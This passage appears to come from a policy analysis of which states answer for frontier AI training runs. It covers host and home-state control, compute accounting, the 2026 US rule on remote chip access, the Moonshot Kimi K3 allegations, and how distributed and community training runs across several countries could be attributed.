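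A host state keeps its authority over a foreign operator but shares control with the operator's home state, which becomes a problem when the two governments disagree. If A orders an American operator to hand over a customer's records and Washington forbids it, the company has to break one of the two laws, and it won't necessarily break the American one. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), which surveys where 47 countries and territories stand in the AI industry, concludes that neither hosting an activity nor being home to the company's headquarters is enough to show that a government controls that activity.

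European lawmakers evidently don't think that having a data center in Europe gives them enough control over it. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* describes the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act as having four tiers of requirements for European ownership as well as location, depending on how sensitive the infrastructure is.

### What a host can see and what it can stop

Chips are relatively easy to count on site. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could immediately start visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. But a host that relies on paperwork may not know how many chips it has. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data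 consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, interprets the gap as a sign of smuggling. Some chips that Malaysia might have counted as its own had probably left the country.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. The host can measure a building's electricity use from outside, but Scher and Thiergart expect power draw alone to be a poor way of telling training from other work if the tenant is trying to hide it. The operator knows more because it bills for the chips, but it can't tell from a bill whether the customer is training a model or running one. Only the tenant's code and data would settle that, and the tenant has commercial reasons to keep them secret.

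Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting as a way around this. The data center keeps a register of what its chips do, inspectors verify part of it, and everyone then checks whether the unverified time would be enough for a forbidden run. Suppose a data center in A has 20,000 H100-equivalents. They could perform about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at full speed, enough for a run above 10^26. If inspectors can confirm that 60% of the chip time went to serving customers, the remaining 40% allows at most 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and A can rule out a frontier run without reading the tenant's code. The reasoning fails if the tenant did the rest of the training in another country, unless the two hosts compare registers.

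The main technical difficulty is confirming the 60%. Inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, but those computers would have to be secure enough to protect the tenant's secrets. Inspectors could also limit the network. A group of 128 chips might have fast connections to each other but only a slow one to the outside, which could carry text to customers but would be too slow for the data that chips exchange during a large training run. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most such methods needed years of development, but they assumed the opponent was a state determined to cheat. A host checking a commercial tenant, with an operator that wants to keep its license, should have an easier job.

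If A finds a forbidden run, it can order the operator to suspend the customer, or it can seize the chips or have the power cut. Cutting the power would also cut off every other customer in the building, so a government would probably do it only in an emergency. None of these measures gets rid of the model, because developers save copies of the parameters during training, and a tenant that has sent a copy abroad can continue from there on other chips. A host's power to stop a run is therefore most useful before the run begins. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that hosts of training chips could require audits of algorithms and datasets before allowing training to start.

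A developer that dislikes such a requirement can rent computing power elsewhere. Experts interviewed for the 2023 map said that developers could usually train models in American data centers without much loss of performance, so distance does little to stop them from leaving a strict host country. Scarcity is a bigger obstacle, because few places have enough chips for a frontier training run and the chips' owners may have promised them to someone else.

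Even a host state with perfect oversight would miss development elsewhere. State B's pledge wouldn't cover its own companies' training runs abroad, including those of Chinese developers that rent chips in other countries, and C's wouldn't cover the foreign models that its people use every day. A territorial pledge would also miss a data center in orbit, which would have no host state on the ground.

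### Is it fair to charge the host?

A's government could object that the rule holds it responsible for decisions made elsewhere. The developer in B decided to train the model, chose its size and planned the safety tests. In the climate dispute, the best argument for counting emissions where the factory stands was that people there control the furnace. In a data center, the managers choose the chips and the cooling, but a tenant chooses what to train. Düvel and García-Portela's test for emissions makes responsibility depend on knowing about the harm and being able to avoid it. A may meet only the second condition, because it could have refused the tenant but may not have known what the tenant was doing.

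The usual reply is that hosts chose this business and earn from it, and they do seek it. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a tracker from an American think tank, recorded more new government-backed infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. Host governments were often sponsors of the projects cataloged by Richardson and colleagues. The OECD lists jobs, investment and the power to enforce rules among the benefits of having data centers at home.

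How much a host earns is less clear. In a World Bank working paper, *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, Lokshin (2026) models 85 countries as possible exporters of computing power. Hardware makes up most of the cost and sells at world prices, so much of the economic rent presumably goes to the chip supplier, often a foreign company. The host also bears the local costs, which Hawkins and colleagues list as energy, water, land and the effects on nearby communities.

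Because A chose to host, it is fair to give it duties that a host can carry out. It can keep a register of large clusters, admit inspectors, and require operators to turn away customers who won't declare their frontier runs. It can also charge operators for this work. The case for holding A responsible for how well a foreign developer tests its model is much weaker, since A may have no access to the model and no one qualified to examine it.

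A poorer host such as A could also lose business if a territorial duty applied there but not next door. In Lokshin's model, the cost of producing computing power differs by only 12–20% between countries, so modest regulatory obstacles can wipe out the advantage of cheap electricity. But most would-be exporters in the model are held back by a lack of institutional credibility, which includes stable regulation and enforceable data rules. A predictable duty that all hosts share might therefore do A little harm, and could even reassure its customers.

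## Who answers for a training run on chips rented in a third country?

When a developer rents chips abroad, the territorial and nationality rules attribute its training run to different states, and another government often has some power over the run. Most frontier developers use chips of American design, so the United States can obstruct a Chinese company's training run in Thailand, although neither rule would count that run as American. In November 2026 the US government restricted such rentals with a regulation that controls who may use the chips but doesn't determine whose pledge covers the model. The drafters still had to decide which rented computing to treat as Chinese, and they used both territory and nationality.

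### From the chip maker to the tenant

A rented training run can involve five kinds of company. The chip maker, most often Nvidia, designs the processors, orders them from factories mainly in Taiwan, and supplies the firms that build servers. An owner buys the servers, often on credit. A data center operator provides the building, electricity, cooling and network connection. A cloud reseller may buy computing time in bulk and resell it in smaller contracts. The tenant sends in its code and data and takes away a trained model. One firm can do several of these jobs, and a big cloud provider often owns the servers, runs the building and sells the computing time.

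| Link | State with the most direct hold | What that state can do | Where its hold weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | The maker's home state, usually the United States | Refuse an export license | After delivery |
| Owner | The host state for the hardware, the owner's home state for the company | Seize the servers, or penalize the company | The owner may know little beyond the rent |
| Data center operator | The host state | Inspect the site, withdraw permits, cut the power | The operator can't read the tenant's code |
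| Cloud reseller | The state where it is registered | Demand its customer records | The customer may be another reseller |
| Tenant | The tenant's home state | Demand training records, give orders to managers | It can't send inspectors into a foreign building |

US export controls extend to chips that never pass through the United States. The US government may claim authority over goods made entirely abroad with American technology, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). A chip shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a data center in Malaysia can therefore need an American license.

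Reports of a deal inside China describe a rental chain in unusual detail, though the supposed tenant disputes them. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) summarizes financing documents that Bloomberg saw. According to these, Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, agreed in August 2026 to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips in the western city of Qingyang for 432 million yuan ($64.8 million). The owner is Lingmeixin, a Beijing company that describes itself on its website as a drone distributor. It borrowed 200 million yuan from a bank to buy the servers, and offered them and the Moonshot contract as security. The company that sold the servers mainly deals in alcoholic drinks, and the documents don't show where it got them. Sales of B300s to China need an American license, and Bloomberg couldn't confirm that anyone had obtained one.

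Moonshot disputes the documents' accuracy. It says it has no business relationship with the owner and took no part in the financing. Nvidia and Super Micro, which makes the servers, deny doing business with the firms involved. After Bloomberg asked for comment, Moonshot's name no longer appeared in the records.

The servers are in China, and the companies renting, owning and financing them are all Chinese, so both the territorial and the nationality rule would attribute any training on them to China. Attribution would be harder if the same servers were in Malaysia. A regulator there would find a drone distributor's name on the hardware and need the rental contract to learn that an AI developer was using it.

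### Southeast Asia and the Gulf

Singapore paused approvals for new data centers from 2019 to 2022, and much of the demand moved across the strait to Johor, Malaysia. In 2024, Singapore's government put the country's data center capacity at more than 1.4 gigawatts. The Malaysian company YTL has planned a 500-megawatt campus in Johor, enough to power roughly 350,000 H100s if it held nothing else. Malaysian, Singaporean and American companies own and operate data centers in the region, and the tenants include ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) describes the region's data center industry as booming and the access Chinese firms have had there as a loophole. The most specific reports of a frontier developer renting chips in Thailand and Indonesia concern Moonshot.

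In the Gulf, state-backed companies own more of the hardware, and American developers are prominent users. OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the Emirati company G42 would build a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. Later in 2025, Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced a 500-megawatt data center with xAI. A model that OpenAI trained in Abu Dhabi would count for the UAE under the territorial rule and for the United States under the nationality rule.

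In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips for these projects, provided they met security and reporting requirements. A GB300 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit calculations. Running all of its chips at 40% of peak speed, either company could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 33 days.

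The Gulf remained under licensing in late 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November regulation restores license requirements for three groups of countries, one of which includes the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Licensing lets Washington set terms before the chips arrive and refuse the next shipment if the owner breaks those terms. Until that month, Washington could not do this with most buyers in Southeast Asia, because exporters could send them the same chips without a license.

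### Buying a chip and renting it

American export controls long applied to the sale of a chip but not to the sale of time on it. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, advised that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its rules. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to an alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data center could therefore sell computing time to a customer in a country even if shipping the chips there required a license.

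The rules were stricter for buying chips than for renting them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced a license requirement for advanced chips going to Chinese companies abroad. It covered any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent (the company at the top of an ownership chain) in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. An exporter would therefore have needed a license to sell GB300s to a Chinese developer's Thai subsidiary, but the developer could apparently have rented the same chips from a Thai-owned data center in Thailand without one.

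In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration tried to extend chip licensing to the whole world through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule also added a control on the weights of certain advanced models that their developers keep private. Eligibility for data center authorizations also depended on where a company was headquartered, according to a summary on JD Supra. Companies from a list of favored places could apply for a "universal" authorization, those from most other countries only for a "national" one, and those from Macau and the embargoed states for neither.

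The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and repealed it, including its control on model weights, in November 2026. In between, exporters weren't sure what still applied, because the Diffusion Rule had absorbed part of the 2023 license requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, confirmed that chips going to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still required a license. But it didn't require bona fide data center operators to stop using the chips they already had.

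### The Moonshot allegation

On July 16, 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Six days later the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of breaking American export rules. He alleged in a post on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models" (Quartz, 2026).

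This is a fairly loose allegation. The word "likely" shows that the training is an inference, and the quoted sentence doesn't identify Kimi K3 as the model trained in Thailand, although news reports made that connection.

Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which means using its outputs to train another model. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reports that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into Kimi K3, and that researchers disagreed about whether there was enough time between the two releases. China's Ministry of Commerce, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), rejected the charge and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. According to the Thai newspaper Thairath, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the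 government was considering a trade blacklisting, and possibly sanctions if it confirmed intellectual property violations. Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that Nvidia's chief executive favored embracing Chinese AI instead of banning it.

Acquiring servers and accessing them raise different legal questions, though Kratsios treated both as violations. If Moonshot acquired GB300 servers, the exporter needed a license under the 2023 requirement, wherever the servers were. If Moonshot only rented time on somebody else's chips in Thailand, the Bureau's advice of 2009 and 2014 suggests that no license was needed unless another control applied.

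Suppose, for the sake of argument, that Moonshot did train Kimi K3 on rented chips in Thailand.

| Rule | Who would answer for the run | What that state could have done | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial | Thailand | Required the operator to register the run, or stopped it | It may have known only the operator or a reseller |
| Nationality | China | Required tests and training records from Moonshot | It would need Thai help to inspect the site |
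| Market | Every state where Kimi K3 is on offer, probably including the United States | Restricted sales or business use | Anyone could already download the model |

There is good evidence of an American market for earlier Kimi models. Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent, and that DoorDash gives lower-level work to Kimi K2.6. Thinking Machines, another American developer, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for one of its own models. A market rule would thus make the United States responsible for testing a Chinese model trained in Thailand, but if the model were open-weight, the testing would come too late to prevent its spread.

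Suppose the allegation is false and Moonshot trained Kimi K3 in China. The territorial rule would then attribute the run to China instead of Thailand. The other two rules would give the same results, because neither depends on where the chips were. Moonshot's nationality is easy to determine because it is a Beijing company with Alibaba and Tencent among its investors. When two governments dispute the location of a run, a nationality rule can let testing go ahead while investigators look for the chips. But it doesn't help Thailand find out whether somebody is carrying out an undeclared frontier run on its soil.

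### The American rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. The accompanying press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule and describes its aim as bringing remote access into line with controls on physical shipments.

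Under the main provision, suppliers need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will give a significant volume of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another embargoed state. This includes indirect access, so the requirement still applies if a reseller is between the data center and the Chinese developer. Officials decide applications case by case.

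The provision also applies after the chips are delivered. If a data center bought its chips for other customers and later starts serving a Chinese developer on this scale, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer needs a license, even though the chips haven't moved. Data centers that were already providing such a service have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media.

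Under the other new requirement, advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a license because the Bureau considers the risk of diversion there too high. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the supplier files reports, but they are not exempt from the provision on Chinese customers.

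| Data center | Company receiving the chips | Main customer | New license requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | Thai | Thai | Yes, because of the destination |
| Thailand | American | American | No, if the supplier files reports |
| Thailand | American | Chinese, above the threshold | Yes, because of the customer |
| Japan | Japanese | Japanese | No |
| Japan | Japanese | Chinese, above the threshold | Yes, because of the customer |

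The result depends on the location of the building, the nationality of the company receiving the chips and the nationality of the tenant, but not on where the tenant will sell its model. American officials look at the tenant's nationality because they mainly want to limit Chinese companies. They can't observe every rental or resale, so they also use location as a rough sign of where chips might be diverted. A $3 billion discrepancy in Malaysia's trade figures for server shipments to China helps explain why Malaysia is on the list.

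Under a pledge to test frontier models, the location of the chips would instead determine who must look for undeclared runs. A Thai data center that an export official might find suspicious could simply be where a treaty inspector starts looking.

### How much computing is "significant"?

Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12,000,000 of "aggregate total processing performance". Total processing performance, or TPP, multiplies a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. For an H100, working with 16-bit numbers, that is 989 × 16 = 15,824. If the aggregate is the plain sum for all the chips, as the name suggests, the threshold converts as follows:

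*12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s*

*758 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second at 40% utilization*

*10^25 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 33 million seconds, or about 386 days*

A run of 10^26 FLOP on the same chips would take more than ten years. To finish it in 90 days, a developer would need about 32,500 H100s, or 43 times the threshold.

The threshold is therefore much too low to identify frontier training. A Chinese company could exceed it just by running a finished model for its customers. That suits the Bureau, which wants to limit the running of advanced models as well as their training. A low threshold also makes it harder to assemble a large cluster from many small rentals, and the rule adds up computing across linked data centers. In a pledge about frontier models, 758 H100s might work as the point at which operators must identify their tenant, but it would be a poor definition of the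 runs a state has to test.

The rule seems to have had an effect within days. The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that Moonshot abandoned a plan to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center after Washington announced the rule. The deal was probably well above the threshold. Bloomberg estimated that the price in the Qingyang documents, about $2 million per server, was roughly 350% above the American rate, which would make the American rate about $450,000. At that rate, and for a contract of similar length, $150 million would rent about 330 servers, or about 2,600 chips if each server held eight.

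Under a territorial rule, any frontier run on those chips would have counted for Indonesia. Indonesia lost any such run, or never had one, because of a decision in Washington. This is better evidence of American control over rented computing than any legal argument, though it is only one deal. The Qingyang documents, if accurate, suggest that this control is limited, because they describe a developer getting restricted chips anyway at four and a half times the American price. Those servers can't have helped train Kimi K3, since the documents date the deal to August and Moonshot released the model in July.

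### Objections from industry, China and hosts

Lawyers for the industry object to the Bureau's account of the past as well as to its new requirements. Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's assertions about earlier data center deals with Chinese tenants "significant but contestable". If the Bureau is right, some operators who relied on the old advice that renting out computing power was not an export may have broken the law before the new rule existed. The firm also expects arguments about the threshold and about how to add up computing at several sites, and advises companies to consider commenting before the January 19, 2027 deadline. The rule also has no minimum share of American content, so exporters can't avoid it by putting the chips into a foreign-made server.

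On November 17, China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). China could have a principled objection as well as a commercial one. The United States is regulating a contract between, say, a Thai operator and a Chinese tenant because of the origin of the chips, and the usual territorial and nationality grounds for jurisdiction don't obviously cover such a contract.

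Host states have their own reasons to object. A Malaysian company must now wait for a license to receive chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can receive if the supplier files reports. Under the same rule, if a country tolerates evasion, the Commerce Department will consider import restrictions, further license requirements and a lower status for that country in its export control system. Host states therefore have to answer to the United States for what tenants do on their soil, under conditions they didn't negotiate. A territorial pledge would at least let them set those conditions themselves.

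The US may also want to protect the public by keeping dangerous capabilities from rivals, and a host that profits from ignoring the risk deserves little sympathy. But the American exemption is hard to justify on those grounds alone, because an American-owned data center in Johor can also attract Chinese tenants. That is presumably why the provision on customers applies to it.

In January 2026, the US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export control law to remote access itself. The Bureau's rule instead applies to the export, re-export or transfer of chips, and treats a change of customer as a kind of transfer. A law that covered access directly would leave operators less room to argue that nothing had been transferred. It would also make the United States' claim over foreign data centers more explicit, which hosts might like even less.

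### What each state could promise

The American rule now requires operators to investigate their customers' headquarters and ownership. If Thailand promised to keep a register of large clusters and their tenants, it could ask operators for the same records. It would also have to ask whether each tenant plans a frontier training run, which the American rule does not require operators to find out.

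China is better placed than Thailand to promise that Moonshot will test its models. But if Moonshot told Beijing that it had trained a model on GB300s in Thailand, and Beijing passed this on under an international pledge, the United States could use the report as grounds for sanctioning the company. A developer in that position has a strong reason to keep the rental out of its records, and its government may prefer not to ask about it.

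States could reduce this conflict by letting the home state report a run's size and test results without naming the hardware. That would protect the tenant from export enforcement, but inspectors could no longer match the report with the host's register, so an undeclared run would be easier to hide. If states have pledged to test models before release, the test results matter more than the data center's location, but inspectors checking a cap on training compute need to know where the chips are.

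The United States has no duty toward a run like this under the territorial or nationality rule, but it can do more than most states to make the run visible. It could, for instance, grant a chip license only if the data center agrees to report large training runs to the host government. This wouldn't require a new kind of license, because the Gulf approvals already make reporting a condition of access to chips. But Washington would have to share some of the information, and the condition would work only for chips the buyer still needs a license to get.

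## How can a training run spread over several countries be assigned?

A territorial rule can handle rented chips if they are all in one state. It is harder to apply to distributed training, in which one run uses several data centers. If the sites are in three countries, each host has only part of the run in its territory, and a run well above a reporting threshold can look like three runs below it. The hosts then need to agree on how to divide the run among themselves, or on which state to assign all of it to.

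### Why training usually needs chips close together

A model learns in small steps. At each step, the chips process a batch of training text and calculate a gradient, which indicates how to change each parameter to reduce the model's errors. A frontier run splits every batch among many thousands of chips, which have to combine their gradients before the next step so that every copy of the model changes in the same way. Chips that finish early wait for the others, so one failure or slow connection can hold up the whole run.

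Fast dedicated cables inside a data center keep the wait for each data exchange short, but over the ordinary internet the wait would make training impractical. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers training DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, over connections that upload 60 megabits per second, a typical speed for a home. Each exchange would take about eight days and the run needs about 235,000 of them, so training would take about 5,000 years.

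A developer can get around this by building much faster links between its sites, or by having the sites communicate less often.

### Fast links between one developer's sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical training run at 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 km of dedicated fiber. The sites would work synchronously, combining gradients after every batch as chips in one building do. Each batch would take about five seconds to process and the gradients less than a quarter of a second to exchange, so a 100-day run would last at most five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

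A network of that length in Europe could cross many borders. Oceans are a bigger obstacle, because the links in this scenario carry 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of the MAREA cable under the Atlantic. The scenario assumes a model with 72 trillion parameters, but by the same arithmetic even a model with 2 trillion would need most of MAREA's capacity. Synchronous frontier training is therefore more plausible between neighboring countries than between continents.

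The large labs already train models across several sites. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Google used several data centers for its first Gemini model, and quotes an analyst who put Microsoft's deals with fiber companies to connect its data centers at more than $10 billion. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) report in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were also trained across sites, but note that the distances between the sites are not public. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings. Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model at two data centers 1,000 km apart.

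None of these accounts describes a training run spread over more than one country. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single large campus as long as it can get enough electricity, because using several sites requires more permits and adds points of failure. Regulators are therefore not known to have missed a cross-border frontier run, though one is worth preparing for.

### How sites can train with less communication

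Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a method called DiLoCo in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites compare results. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), also from Google DeepMind, sets out the procedure for M sites that each take H steps between exchanges:

1. Each site starts with the same parameters, θ, and its own portion of the training data.
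2. Each site trains its copy for H steps without contacting the others. These are the inner steps.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the old ones. For site m the difference is *Δₘ = θ − θₘ*.
4. The sites average their differences: *Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) ÷ M*.
5. In the outer step, the system treats this average as if it were a gradient and uses it to update θ. The simplest update is *new θ = θ − Δ*, which is the same as averaging the copies. DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries over part of the previous updates, and this produces a much better model.
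6. Every site replaces its copy with the new θ and starts again.

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00 and three sites move it to 0.90, 0.94 and 0.98. The differences are 0.10, 0.06 and 0.02, which average 0.06, so the simplest update sets the parameter to 0.94 at all three sites.

With 500 inner steps, the sites need about 1/500 of the bandwidth, and the original researchers found only a small loss of quality. The loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI cites results in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. At that rate, an eight-site run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would produce a model about as good as a single-site run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP. A distributed run therefore reaches a FLOP threshold at a slightly lower level of capability than a single-site run does.

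Later versions of the method make it harder for one host state to stop a run. In the original, a slow site delays the others each time they exchange updates. Decoupled DiLoCo uses a central synchronizer, which collects updates from whichever sites are ready and continues without the rest. Google DeepMind's researchers simulated 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year. Dividing the chips into eight independent groups raised the share of time spent on useful work from 40% to 80%, and some part of the system was nearly always training. A run that can continue when chips fail would also continue if a government cut the power at one site.

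The method has also worked over long distances. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Decoupled DiLoCo trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, over links of 2–5 gigabits per second, and that it matched single-site training on standard tests. The guide suggests that countries could contribute computing from their own data centers without sending sensitive data to a central one. Governments pooling their chips may therefore be the first to run large training across borders, and they would at least know about each other's involvement.

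### Open runs across continents

Small firms have used related methods to train models on computers owned by many people. Kryś and colleagues distinguish this community training from a large developer's use of several data centers. The large developer coordinates and can identify every site, whereas a community run depends on outsiders who may join for a few days and leave.

The compute figures below use the common rule of thumb 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. The totals for Covenant-72B come from *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), and those for Pluralis-8B come from *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026).

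| Model | Organizer | Year | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate FLOP | Who could contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Approved participants |
| Consilience | Nous Research | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10^23 | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Anyone |
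| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | Anyone |

Lidin and colleagues call their training run the largest of this kind. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, and a blockchain-based system rewarded useful contributions. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. For a smaller model, Pluralis-8B, 330 contributors trained over 40 days, most of them using consumer graphics cards connected over the internet.

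Community training runs use far less compute than frontier runs. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 1,000 times as much as Covenant-72B. The compute used in community runs has grown about 20-fold a year, against fivefold for frontier training, but Epoch AI doubts that their organizers will gather enough for a frontier run this decade.

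A fixed threshold is easier to reach than a moving frontier. Covenant-72B is about 210 times below 10^26 FLOP, and growth of 20-fold a year would close that gap in less than two years, but that pace would be hard to sustain. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have supplied only about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Community training is therefore not yet a problem for a pledge that starts at 10^26 FLOP, but it already is for one with a much lower threshold. All four runs exceed the 10^22 FLOP at which the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues begins to require approval.

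### Six results for one run

Suppose a developer carries out a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP at three sites, with 50% of the computing in state E, 30% in F and 20% in G. Its engineers direct the run from an office in F and store the final weights in G. Each state has pledged to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP.

| Rule | Counts for E | Counts for F | Counts for G | Who reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
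| Each site separately | 6 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 | Nobody |
| Share of FLOP, once the whole run exceeds the threshold | 6 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 | All three, each for its share |
| Largest site | 1.2 × 10^26 | 0 | 0 | E |
| Where the engineers direct the run | 0 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 0 | F |
| Where the final weights are | 0 | 0 | 1.2 × 10^26 | G |
| Jointly to all hosts | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | All three, each for the whole run |

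If states count each site separately, they miss the run completely, even though all three hosts fully comply with their pledges. Dividing the run by FLOP has the same result if each state compares only its own share with the threshold. The states have to compare the whole run with the threshold before dividing it.

Dividing the run into shares makes sense if the states have promised to limit their yearly computing totals. The three shares add up to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, the amount of computing that took place, whereas joint attribution would count the whole run three times and add 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP to the combined total. But shares are little use for a duty to test, which can't be divided.

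The states would also need to agree on which computing to divide. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, the model produces many attempts at a problem and the developer uses their scores to adjust its parameters. Epoch AI reports that Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 project used four times as much compute to produce the attempts as to adjust the model. Because producing attempts doesn't itself change the parameters, a strict reading of "training" could leave out 80% of such a run's compute, and a state that hosted only that part would appear to have hosted no training.

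The largest-site rule is simple and names a single state, but that state may have hosted less of the work than another. If one site in state E did 40% of the work and three sites in state F did 20% each, the run would be assigned to E even though F hosted most of it. Adding up each state's sites first would fix this, but if the sites change during training, states might not know which of them hosted the most work until it ends. In a run like Pluralis-8B, where the average contributor did about 0.3% of the work, the location of the largest site is a poor basis for assigning the run.

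Attributing the run to the place where people direct it better reflects who controls it. The engineers in F choose the data, hold the test results and can end the run everywhere, which no host can be sure of doing. Even open runs have had people in this role so far. Covenant AI adjusted the training schedule of Covenant-72B when fewer participants than expected joined, and again when progress slowed near the end, while a validator selected which contributions to use. Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that no training system was yet fully decentralized, though some developers want to build one. If they succeed, there will be no directing group whose location could be used to assign the run. A more ordinary difficulty is that engineers can work from several countries at once or change countries during the run.

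Where the model is stored is the weakest basis for assigning a run. Under DiLoCo, every site has a complete copy of the model after each full exchange, so E and F hold nearly the same model as G. The final copy is also easy to move. At 16 bits per parameter, Covenant-72B takes up about 144 gigabytes, which a 2-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in ten minutes. In other designs, no participant has a whole model. Pluralis split its model among the contributors, and *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) describes small experiments in which each worker trains one block of the model on its own.

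Joint attribution is the safest choice for reporting. Every host has a duty to report however the run is split, so if one fails to, the others may still reveal the run. Three reports on one run do little harm if they share a reference number that lets reviewers recognize the duplicates. Three sets of safety tests would be more of a burden, and the states could reasonably leave those to F, where the people who know the model work.

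A duty to stop the run is harder to share. If the sites train synchronously, E can halt the run by shutting down its half, at least until the developer rearranges the work. With Decoupled DiLoCo, the sites in F and G could continue at half speed without E. Stopping the run would then require all three hosts to act together, or F to order the engineers to stop.

Full duties would also be excessive for a state with a handful of contributors to a community run. The pledge could exempt states that host less than, say, 5% of a run. But if a run had 330 equal contributors, each in a different place, every host would be exempt, so the pledge would still need to name the state where the organizer works as responsible.

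### When do separate sites count as one?

Two existing texts contain clauses for counting several sites together, though neither was written to attribute a training run to a state. The American chip rule of November 2026 applies its threshold, equal to about 758 H100s, to a single data center or to "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster, a law firm, describes these as sites on a common network that pool resources, divide work and copy data to one another, so that they operate as one. Digital connections count as links. The firm advises companies with several sites to check whether the government might treat those sites as one.

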